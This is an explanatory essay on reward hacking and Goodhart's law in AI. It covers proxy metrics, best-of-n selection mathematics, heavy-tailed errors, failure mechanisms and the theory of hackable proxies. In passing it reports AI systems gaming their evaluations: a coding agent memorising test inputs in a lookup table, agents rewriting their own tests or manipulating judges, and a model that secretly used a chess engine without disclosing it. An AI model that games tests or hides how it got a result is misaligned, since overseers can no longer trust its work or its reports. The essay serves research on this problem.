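# When Proxy Metrics Fail in Separate Areas of AI: Common Mechanism, Independent Evidence and the Number of Cases Needed

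## Proxies, targets and optimisation pressure

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of something people want but cannot easily measure. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such metrics at nearly every stage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists common examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. In many areas of AI, the score has risen while the thing it stood for has not. These failures might all be instances of one pattern, or they might be separate accidents that look alike, and the answer affects how far anyone should trust a new metric.

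Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to write software, illustrate the parts of the problem. Suppose a developer asks one for a small database and supplies unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of the code and check the result. The target is what the developer wants, a database that works. The proxy is the share of tests that pass. The optimiser is whatever process raises the proxy, such as the agent rewriting its code after each failed test or the training procedure that rewards it for passing. Optimisation pressure is how hard that process pushes, which can be measured in rounds of rewriting, training steps or candidate programs tried.

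The pass rate cannot show whether the database works, so a study needs a second measurement, the target measure. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built one for 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each task has two sets of tests. In the database task, the visible tests check the commands for selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them in single queries, as a real user would. The hidden tests check only what the written specification requires, and for every task a reference program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

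They call the difference the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not achieve the target, whether or not this is intentional. The lookup table looks deliberate, while a database whose commands work individually but not together may just be poorly engineered. Both count towards the gap. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, which fits poor engineering at least as well as gaming.

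Target measures have errors of their own. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used human judgement in place of hidden tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what code enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who wrote what, and approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this by expressing the maintainers' approval rates as a share of that 68%. After the correction, the automated tests gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. Without it, the gap would have been about 35 points, so roughly ten points of apparent failure in the proxy depend on how one handles noise in the target measure. The AI agents also had no chance to revise their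 work after comments, as human contributors usually do, and METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what they can do.

### Why developers use proxies at all

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives several reasons why it may be impossible to optimise a target directly. The true goal may take too long to compute, nobody may be able to describe it precisely, or nobody may know what it is. The paper's example is the quality of being a good scientist. Institutions replace it with the impact of a scientist's work, and then replace impact with the number of citations.

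Software has the same difficulty in a milder form. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff judged agents' work by hand, looking at documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests as well as whether the core function worked. Unit tests check little of this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests from open-source projects are also sometimes too strict, because their writers meant to check one particular change rather than every valid solution.

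A human expert could catch most of these errors but could not review the vast number of attempts that an agent makes in training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, describes a trade-off between three properties of a good training signal. The signal has to be easy to produce at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust when a model is optimised against it. Unit tests are easy to scale and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges are easy to scale and more faithful, but a model can learn to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert review is faithful and robust but too slow to use at scale. The team adds that users often cannot state their full expectations until they see a result that violates one, so any specification written in advance omits part of the target.

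Running tests slows the training of coding agents. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes reward models that score an agent's work without running the hidden tests. This score is a proxy for the test result, which is already a proxy for working software, much as citations are a proxy for impact.

A further reason, which would apply even if measurement took no effort, is that an optimiser has to choose between options. To keep one program out of ten, or to decide which of two behaviours to reinforce, it needs an overall ranking, and a list of separate virtues does not provide one when the virtues conflict. The Qwen Team's judge for web pages uses a checklist that averages about 26 items per task, of which 38% concern function and 13% visual appearance. Any rule for combining those items into one score also determines how much visual polish makes up for a broken button. People who want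 both polish and working buttons may never have decided on that trade-off, but the optimiser will act on it anyway.

### Three ways to optimise an AI system

The most thorough method changes a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how probable each next piece of text is. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. For coding tasks, the Qwen Team uses a script as the scorer, and it returns only pass or fail. Before using a script, the team checks that it fails the broken version of the software and passes the repaired one. A script that meets this requirement may still accept a bad repair.

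Where no test exists, developers often train a reward model, a second model that gives each output a numerical score. Usually, people mark the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. It can also learn preferences that nobody intended. Rogero recounts a case from 2026 in which OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Chatbots trained with it mentioned these creatures more and more, and so did further models that OpenAI trained on some of their outputs.

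Best-of-n selection works without changing the model's parameters. The system produces n outputs for the same request, the proxy scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. Optimisation pressure grows with n. Zhao and colleagues tested several search strategies, including a similar one in which an agent repeatedly revises its program and the procedure keeps whichever version has passed the most visible tests so far. Developers also combine selection with training. In one experiment, the Qwen Team used its web-page judge to filter sets of four candidates and then trained the model on the remaining candidates.

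Prompt optimisation also keeps the parameters fixed, but changes the model's written instructions. A program, often another language model, proposes a new wording, runs the system on sample tasks, scores the results with the proxy, and keeps the wording if the score improved. After many rounds, the prompt may contain advice that helps with the work in general, or phrases that only raise the proxy score. Someone who rents access to a model and cannot change its parameters can still optimise it this way.

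Comparing pressure across methods is awkward, because a training step has no fixed equivalent in candidates sampled or prompts tried. Researchers often turn to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (It shares a word with the divergence between a proxy and its target, but is a different thing.) Write q(y) for the probability that the original system gives output y, and p(y) for the probability after optimisation. Then

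KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In words: take the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become, and average it over the outputs that the optimised system produces. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. If a model that used to split evenly between two answers now gives the first 90% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. At 99% it is about 0.64.

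If ties between scores are rare, best-of-n selection multiplies an output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the system's outputs that score lower. The distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With four candidates the distance is 0.64, the same as when the probability of one of two outcomes rises from 50% to 99%. With a thousand it is about 5.9, so using 250 times as many samples increases the distance only about ninefold.

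Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far training moves a system from its starting point. They subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so a change in behaviour increases the total only if it raises the proxy by more than the penalty. KL divergence is a usable but crude measure of optimisation pressure. It counts every change in behaviour, including harmless changes of style, and two systems with the same divergence from their starting points may have changed in quite different ways.

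### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than modern AI, and its best-known statement comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to base policy on the quantity of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that any observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper containing this remark in 1975, according to *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of Goodhart.

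In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. The period also saw an oil shock and a property boom and bust, which could have disrupted the relationships regardless of policy. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures governments had chosen as targets. This comparison is the strongest part of the evidence, though part of the pattern could arise without any pressure, because the measure with the best past record has the most room to get worse.

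Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a related conclusion about social statistics in the same decade. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably has the better claim to priority. Campbell held that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions. Campbell thought such tests might be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lost their value when the score became the goal of teaching. His claim goes further than Goodhart's because it includes damage to the activity being measured as well as to the statistic. He conceded that most of his evidence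 was anecdotal.

Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which examined the auditing of British universities. By "target" she means the number that people pursue, which in the coding example is the proxy, not the working database. Her wording drops two of Goodhart's qualifications. He wrote of a tendency, and of pressure, which comes in degrees. Her version implies that a measure always stops being good as soon as someone aims at it.

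The Qwen Team makes an even stronger claim, describing reward hacking as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". Its experiments cover four kinds of reward, all for coding agents and all with Qwen models. They are good evidence about coding agents, but a claim about optimisation in general would need to combine them with results from other areas. Whether they can be combined depends on the answers to three questions.

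Failures in separate domains may or may not have a common mechanism. A domain here is an area of AI with its own task, proxy, target and optimiser, and a mechanism is the causal process by which pursuing the proxy separates it from the target. The Texarkana contractors knew what the test was for and had money at stake. The goblins seem to have arisen without any such motive, only from a quirk in a reward model and a training procedure that amplified it. Strathern's sentence describes both cases equally well. This may be because they share a cause, as the general theory of Yohan John and co-authors would suggest, or only because the sentence is very broad.

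The number of domains needed to establish a pattern depends on how independent they are. Chatbots and coding agents often start from the same underlying language models, and the same few companies train them by similar methods. If one flaw in those methods caused ten failures, they would be closer to one observation than to ten. Similarly, Strathern was restating Goodhart, so her sentence and his do not count as two discoveries.

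The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models grow more capable, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks alongside the models. Hidden tests and maintainers' reviews are useful today partly because no one is optimising against them. A developer who trained agents on SpecBench's hidden tests would need a third set of tests to find out whether the database worked.

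## When a gap between proxy and target counts as divergence

People use "Goodhart's law" for at least five different situations. Here, divergence means that the relation between a proxy and its target weakens or reverses as optimisation pressure grows. A gap at a single level of pressure doesn't establish this, because a proxy can sit far above its target and still track it well. SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden tests and METR's 24-point gap between automated tests and maintainers each compare a proxy with its target at only one level.

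The mildest gap is a constant offset. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers a proxy that equals the target plus a fixed number. The offset makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so selecting by the proxy picks the same outputs as selecting by the target, however strong the selection. With shrinkage, the selected outputs are worse than their scores suggest, though still better than an output picked at random. In a plateau, the target stops improving short of its best attainable level while the proxy keeps rising. In a relapse, the target improves and then falls back towards its starting level. In a net loss, the target ends below that level, and the developer would have done better not to optimise.

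Plateaus, relapses and net losses are forms of divergence. An offset is not, because it does not change with pressure. Shrinkage is easy to misjudge because its gap does grow with pressure.

### Shrinkage in a worked example

Suppose the target is the quality of a model's outputs, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the output with the highest proxy score out of 100 averages about 3.5 on the proxy. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of that score, about 1.8, is quality and the other half is error.

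With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.4 on the proxy and 2.7 on the target. The gap has widened from 1.8 to 2.7, but the target score has risen by the same amount. Each extra point on the proxy still brings half a point on the target, however many candidates there are. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The bids may still be a good guide to value even though the winner overpays.

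Progress does slow as the number of candidates N grows, because the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 log N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to analyse best-of-n. In the example, a hundred times as many candidates raised quality by less than one point, which is a small gain for the extra computing but not a failure of the proxy.

The proxy would appear to be failing if judged by its correlation with the target alone. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.71 across all outputs to about 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy score and about 0.22 among the top 0.01%. It falls because scores near the top are similar, so luck accounts for most of the remaining differences.

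### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law using the correlation between proxy and target among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the law is weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative. They describe further optimisation as useless in the weak case and harmful in the strong one. The example with normal distributions is weak by this definition, yet further optimisation is still useful.

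*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) deals with this by adding a benign category, in which the correlation goes to zero but the target goes to its maximum. Weak now means that the target stays below some level short of its maximum. In the paper's table of definitions, strong means that the target goes to its minimum. This changes the label of one important case, in which the target rises and then falls back to its starting average. The 2024 definitions make this case strong, because the correlation turns negative on the way. The 2025 paper lists it as weak, because the target never approaches its minimum. A claim of "strong Goodhart" is therefore ambiguous unless it also describes the path the target took.

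The papers also place the error term differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write proxy = target + error. Majka and El-Mhamdi introduce their model as target = proxy + error, although their results return to the earlier form. The choice matters a good deal when the error is assumed to be independent of the other term. If the error is independent of the target, a high score is partly luck, and shrinkage follows. If it is independent of the proxy, the target rises one for one with the proxy on average, and selection, however strong, produces none of the failures above.

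### What heavy-tailed errors change

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, with a target value of 1, and half are incorrect, with a value of 0. The proxy score is the target value plus an independent error, and the developer keeps only answers that score above a bar. The table shows the share of kept answers that are correct under three kinds of error: a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error that exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1). The same bar is stricter in some columns than in others, so the columns are best read downwards.

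| Bar on the proxy | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

A correct answer scores above 10 if its error exceeds 9, while an incorrect answer needs an error above 10. With normal errors, an error above 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than one above 9, so almost all answers that score above 10 are correct. With exponential errors, it is 2.7 times rarer, and this ratio stays the same at higher thresholds, so the share of correct answers plateaus. With power-law errors, it is only 1.4 times rarer, and the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises. A very high score then shows only that the error was very large, which is almost as likely for an incorrect answer as for a correct one.

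El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same plateau and relapse occur when the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the pattern to best-of-n with any bounded target and to broad families of errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) takes its title from the heavy-tailed case, where a system can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the model it started from.

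A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into that paper, objected that returning to the starting point is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that a training method has failed if it leaves a model no better aligned than before. Both points are fair, which is a good reason to distinguish relapses from net losses.

Selecting outputs whose proxy score clears a bar cannot produce a net loss if the errors are independent of target value. An output with target value g clears a bar m if its error exceeds m − g. A larger g lowers the error needed, so a better output is at least as likely to clear the bar as a worse one, whatever the distribution of errors. Selection that never favours worse outputs over better ones cannot pull the average target value below its unselected level. The same argument covers best-of-n, because a better output is at least as likely to win.

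A net loss therefore requires errors that depend on the target. They need not have heavy tails. Gui and colleagues show that if normal errors vary most widely among the worst outputs, hard enough selection ends up choosing those outputs. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for answers that are simply right or wrong. Let the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually goes to zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

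n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

If the means are one unit apart and the standard deviations differ by half a unit, the turning point n* is about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only a quarter of a unit, n* is about 3,000. A modest change in the scorer can therefore move the turning point beyond the number of samples most developers would draw.

A curve that is still rising does not rule out a later downturn. Gui and colleagues simulated a family of heavy-tailed errors with up to 512 candidates. The heaviest-tailed errors all produced relapses within that range. With the mildest, results were still improving at 512, although in theory they must eventually relapse too.

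Evidence is mixed on whether real scorers' errors have light or heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found the reward models they tested consistent with light tails, while *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports light or heavy tails depending on the model, the reward model and the task. Gui and colleagues found few failures in public data on 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. All the failures were in code generation, but the data had only 32 responses per prompt.

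Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that good outcomes require narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet, that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Tests with 32 or 512 candidates cannot refute a claim about unlimited optimisation pressure, but they are evidence against expecting failure at the pressures developers commonly use. n* can at least be estimated from scored examples.

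### The shapes a curve can take

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking at inference time, when a model is producing answers, as a fall in the target past some threshold while the proxy and the KL divergence from the original system keep rising. To predict it, they rank a model's outputs from lowest to highest proxy score and plot the average target at each rank. If this curve rises at both ends, more selection always improves the target. If it rises at the low end and falls at the high end, the target improves and then declines, as Gao and colleagues had earlier observed with reward models. If it falls at the low end and rises at the high end, the target declines and then improves, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. If it falls at both ends, any selection makes the target worse.

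The condition at the bottom end has limited practical use because it describes selection with n close to zero, while in practice n starts at 1. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when the higher-scoring of two random outputs is better on average. For answers that are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues reduce this condition to a right answer outscoring a wrong one more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy at comparing pairs therefore predicts the start of the curve but not its end, which depends on the highest scores.

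Khalaf and colleagues also state that any bounded target can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger, which is too broad. Suppose the average target at rank u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, where u runs from 0 to 1. This curve slopes upwards at both ends, so by their claim selection should always help. But best-of-n gives 0.42 at n = 1, 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 26, and more than 0.9 at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove the correct limit, which is that the best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than the curve of target against rank. A single dip in a measured target may therefore be temporary. In this example, a study that stopped at n = 26 would have reported a decline that reverses at larger n.

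In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and made the proxy wrong only among its highest scores. Even when the error affected just the top 5%, choosing less greedily scored about 10% higher on the target than plain best-of-n once there were around 50 candidates or more.

### Why the size of a gap does not travel

SpecBench and METR both report their gaps in percentage points, but SpecBench counts individual tests and METR counts whole code changes, so a ten-point gap need not be equally serious in both. Gaps in reward model scores are even harder to compare because the scores have no natural unit. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking and the behaviour of best-of-n unchanged but makes the proxy's apparent gain ten times larger. Wahi warns against comparing such gaps across unrelated benchmarks without first calibrating them.

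*Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, tries two remedies. The first is a rolling correlation between proxy and target, which has no units but can fall while a proxy still works, as in the normal example. The second multiplies the target's rise by a constant to put it on the proxy's scale, then subtracts the result from the proxy's rise. The constant comes from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that proxy and target move in step during that period. Under steady shrinkage the difference correctly stays at zero. If the model exploits the proxy from the start, however, the constant may cancel out the resulting gap and hide the failure.

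In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count a result as reward hacking only if the optimised system achieves less of the target than a base policy for the same task, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must also have correlated with the target under the base policy, which excludes measures that never tracked the target. By this standard, it is not hacking if the target stops improving, or if it improves and then falls back only to the base policy's level. They also divide gains by the standard deviation under the base policy, which removes the units, but a change of one standard deviation in commuting time and one in blood glucose may still not be equally important.

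The direction of the target's change is easier to compare across domains, but it can also depend on the scale. Suppose every output was worth 4 before optimisation, and afterwards half are worth 0 and half are worth 10. The average value has risen from 4 to 5. But if people care about the square root of each output's value, the average of those square roots has fallen from 2 to about 1.6.

### Was there a target at all?

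*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a November 2026 repeat of an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, plays chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. In all 20 games the model used Stockfish, a chess engine available on the machine, and never disclosed this in its final answer. It won 19 and drew one. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file defining them as what one can work out through one's own knowledge and reasoning. The model played five games under this wording, never used the engine and lost them all.

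The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the wording had no effect, all five games without the engine would fall under the new wording only about once in 53,000 times. Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings three times each, then ran ten new games with each of the five most promising. Asking about "your own reasoning" brought engine use down to one game in ten, while defining ability as "your own knowledge" left it at three in ten.

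Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that the original result is weaker evidence of knowing violation. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that this is little comfort, because users need to know before asking that the system will do what they mean and cannot try 41 phrasings to find the one that works.

The disagreement is partly about two different questions. Hoang's question is what the model understood, which matters for judging its intentions. Whether the proxy failed depends on what the testers wanted, even if nobody wrote it down. On the ordinary reading, they wanted to test the model's chess ability, and a win was a bad proxy because the model used Stockfish to get it. If they wanted the model to beat its opponent by any available means, it achieved the target and there was no gap. Researchers who choose between these readings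 after seeing the games can find whichever result they prefer, so they need to fix the target beforehand.

Even on the ordinary reading, the experiment shows reward hacking but not divergence, because it varied the wording while optimisation pressure stayed the same. Showing divergence would require evidence that, for instance, engine use became more common as training on wins continued.

### The target measure is also a proxy

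Whether the engine ran is a matter of record, but most targets are harder to observe, so researchers commonly replace them with a better scorer than the proxy. In another experiment, Khalaf and colleagues treated an established reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues did something similar with a chatbot, but did not train a system directly on their "true" reward model because they found that a system optimized hard enough could exploit it too.

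*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading language models from different companies as its target measure. The panel counts a criterion as met only when all three models agree. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but the paper calls the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Because the panel and the weaker training scorer use the same rubric, comparing them can reveal answers that the training scorer wrongly credits, but it cannot reveal anything that the rubric omits.

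The harm from an imperfect target measure depends on whether its errors are correlated with the proxy's. If the measure is noisy, as METR's maintainers are, but its noise is unrelated to the proxy's errors, selecting on the proxy does not favour outputs that the measure overrates, so the average is still right given enough data. Shared errors make the selected outputs look better than they are. In the normal example, if the target measure has an error as large as the proxy's and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10,000 appears to be worth 4.1 when its real value is 2.7. If the shared error has a heavy tail, the measured target can keep rising after the real one has fallen back. Negatively correlated errors have the reverse effect and can make a sound proxy appear to fail.

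## How optimising a proxy separates it from the target

Optimising a proxy can cause a net loss only if the proxy's errors depend on the target. There are several accounts of how such errors arise, with different assumptions and different predicted curves, so evidence from one domain can favour one account over another.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who has a goal but can observe only a metric, and who keeps only the states of the world where the metric exceeds a threshold. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens.

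Regressional Goodhart is the shrinkage described earlier, as in best-of-n selection with a noisy reward model. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid it. This is true of the overestimate, but an inexact metric can avoid diverging from the target. Anyone who argues that all proxies fail because they are noisy is counting overestimates as failures.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship. The cause is often too simple a model. Suppose that the quality of an answer is x − x²/10, where x is its length in hundreds of words, and that a reward model was trained only on answers of up to a hundred words. Over that range, the straight line "quality equals x" is never wrong by more than 0.1. At a thousand words, it predicts a quality of 10, but the real quality is zero. The relationship itself can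 also change. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, high reward goes with real quality. Later, training pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features such as length dominate the score.

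Causal Goodhart comes from intervening in a system rather than choosing among its existing outputs. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, scores on two tests may both rise, but each becomes less useful for predicting the other because the teacher has changed something that used to make them agree. In the simplest case, someone sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Wahi reports an AI example from a production system in which an automated procedure rewrote a model's prompt and a second model judged the first model's explanations. After one rewrite adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

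Comparing explanations sampled from the original prompt that happened to score well with equally high-scoring ones from the new prompt can help to separate the causal mechanism from the extremal one. If only those from the new prompt are worse than their scores indicate, rewriting the prompt broke the link between score and quality. If both groups fall equally short of their scores, the judge was already unreliable at high scores.

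Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. In one form, which Manheim and Garrabrant identify with Campbell's law, an agent knows which metric the regulator will use and makes high scores coincide with what the agent wants. In the other form, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding high scores. They call this a cobra effect, after a story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The Texarkana contractors fit this description. Wang and colleagues list AI counterparts, including models that manipulate the judge scoring them and coding agents that rewrite their own tests.

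It is less clear that a model which rewrites its tests has aims of its own in the relevant sense. Training could reinforce the behaviour without the model planning it. Direct manipulation of the metric, which is a causal mechanism, would then describe the case just as well. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart and say that the four mechanisms often occur together. One failure can therefore appear under two headings, so a list of failures sorted by mechanism may overstate how many there are.

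### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail without noise or an adversary if it omits something that competes for the same resources. Suppose a developer divides ten units of effort between a measured quality a and an unmeasured quality b, and the proxy is a. The table shows what happens to three possible targets as effort shifts from b to a.

| a | b | Target a × b | Target a + b | Target 2a + b |
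|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the target is the product, it rises with the proxy until a reaches 5 and then falls. Its slope is 10 − 2a, so past that point each further unit does more damage than the last. Full optimisation reduces the target from its starting value of 16 to zero, even though the proxy measured a perfectly throughout. The last two columns show that an incomplete proxy does not always cause harm. If the target is a simple sum, reallocating effort changes nothing, and if a counts double, optimising the incomplete proxy gives the best possible result.

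Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people value many attributes of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and a resource constraint prevents all of them from increasing at once. Fully optimising any such proxy eventually drives people's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is a boundedness condition, roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. It typically holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or requires giving up more of the others, as it grows. The second is that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough to reduce utility that much. The ten-unit example does not meet the second condition, because b cannot fall below zero and so neither can the target.

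Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The proxy includes only the first two, and the squares of all four can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximising the measured pair gives about 7.1 of each and, if the other two stop at zero, a total of 14.1. When optimisation starts from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, the total rises, levels off and then drops below its starting value. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers measure. The loss is limited in this example because pushing an attribute below zero would not free any more resources. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can keep falling and keep releasing resources.

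The harm depends on the measured and unmeasured attributes drawing on the same limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser must leave the unmeasured attributes unchanged, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility does.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a weaker result but draw a stronger conclusion from it. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. They prove that an AI agent guided partly by its evaluation puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than it would under the best possible division of effort, and they describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". But an agent could improve on the target throughout training and still satisfy the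 theorem, as long as it stopped short of the best division.

They also claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation gives it less weight than people do, which is wrong as stated. In one counterexample, an agent divides ten units of effort between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first, at 90% of its real value, and the agent's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on what people want. The agent therefore acts as if the qualities were worth 0.95 and 0.5, and spends 7.8 units on the first, when the best division is 5 and 5. The first quality gets too much effort even though the evaluation undervalues it, because the evaluation ignores the second altogether.

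Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each pair of tools can interact and each interaction can go wrong in its own way. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred give at least 5,050, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of them. This worry is plausible for agents, but the count doesn't show how much each quality matters. A developer who checks the few most important interactions may lose little by ignoring the rest.

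### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. It calls a proxy and target hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, no method of optimisation can raise the proxy while lowering the target.

In one example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or does not. This proxy omits the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of cleaned rooms above a better one.

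The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If every randomised policy is available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the target does and trivial ones that give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and small adjustments to a randomised policy can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment permits. If two weighted sums rank policies differently, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when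 only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy are considered. For any finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but language models usually choose their words at random.

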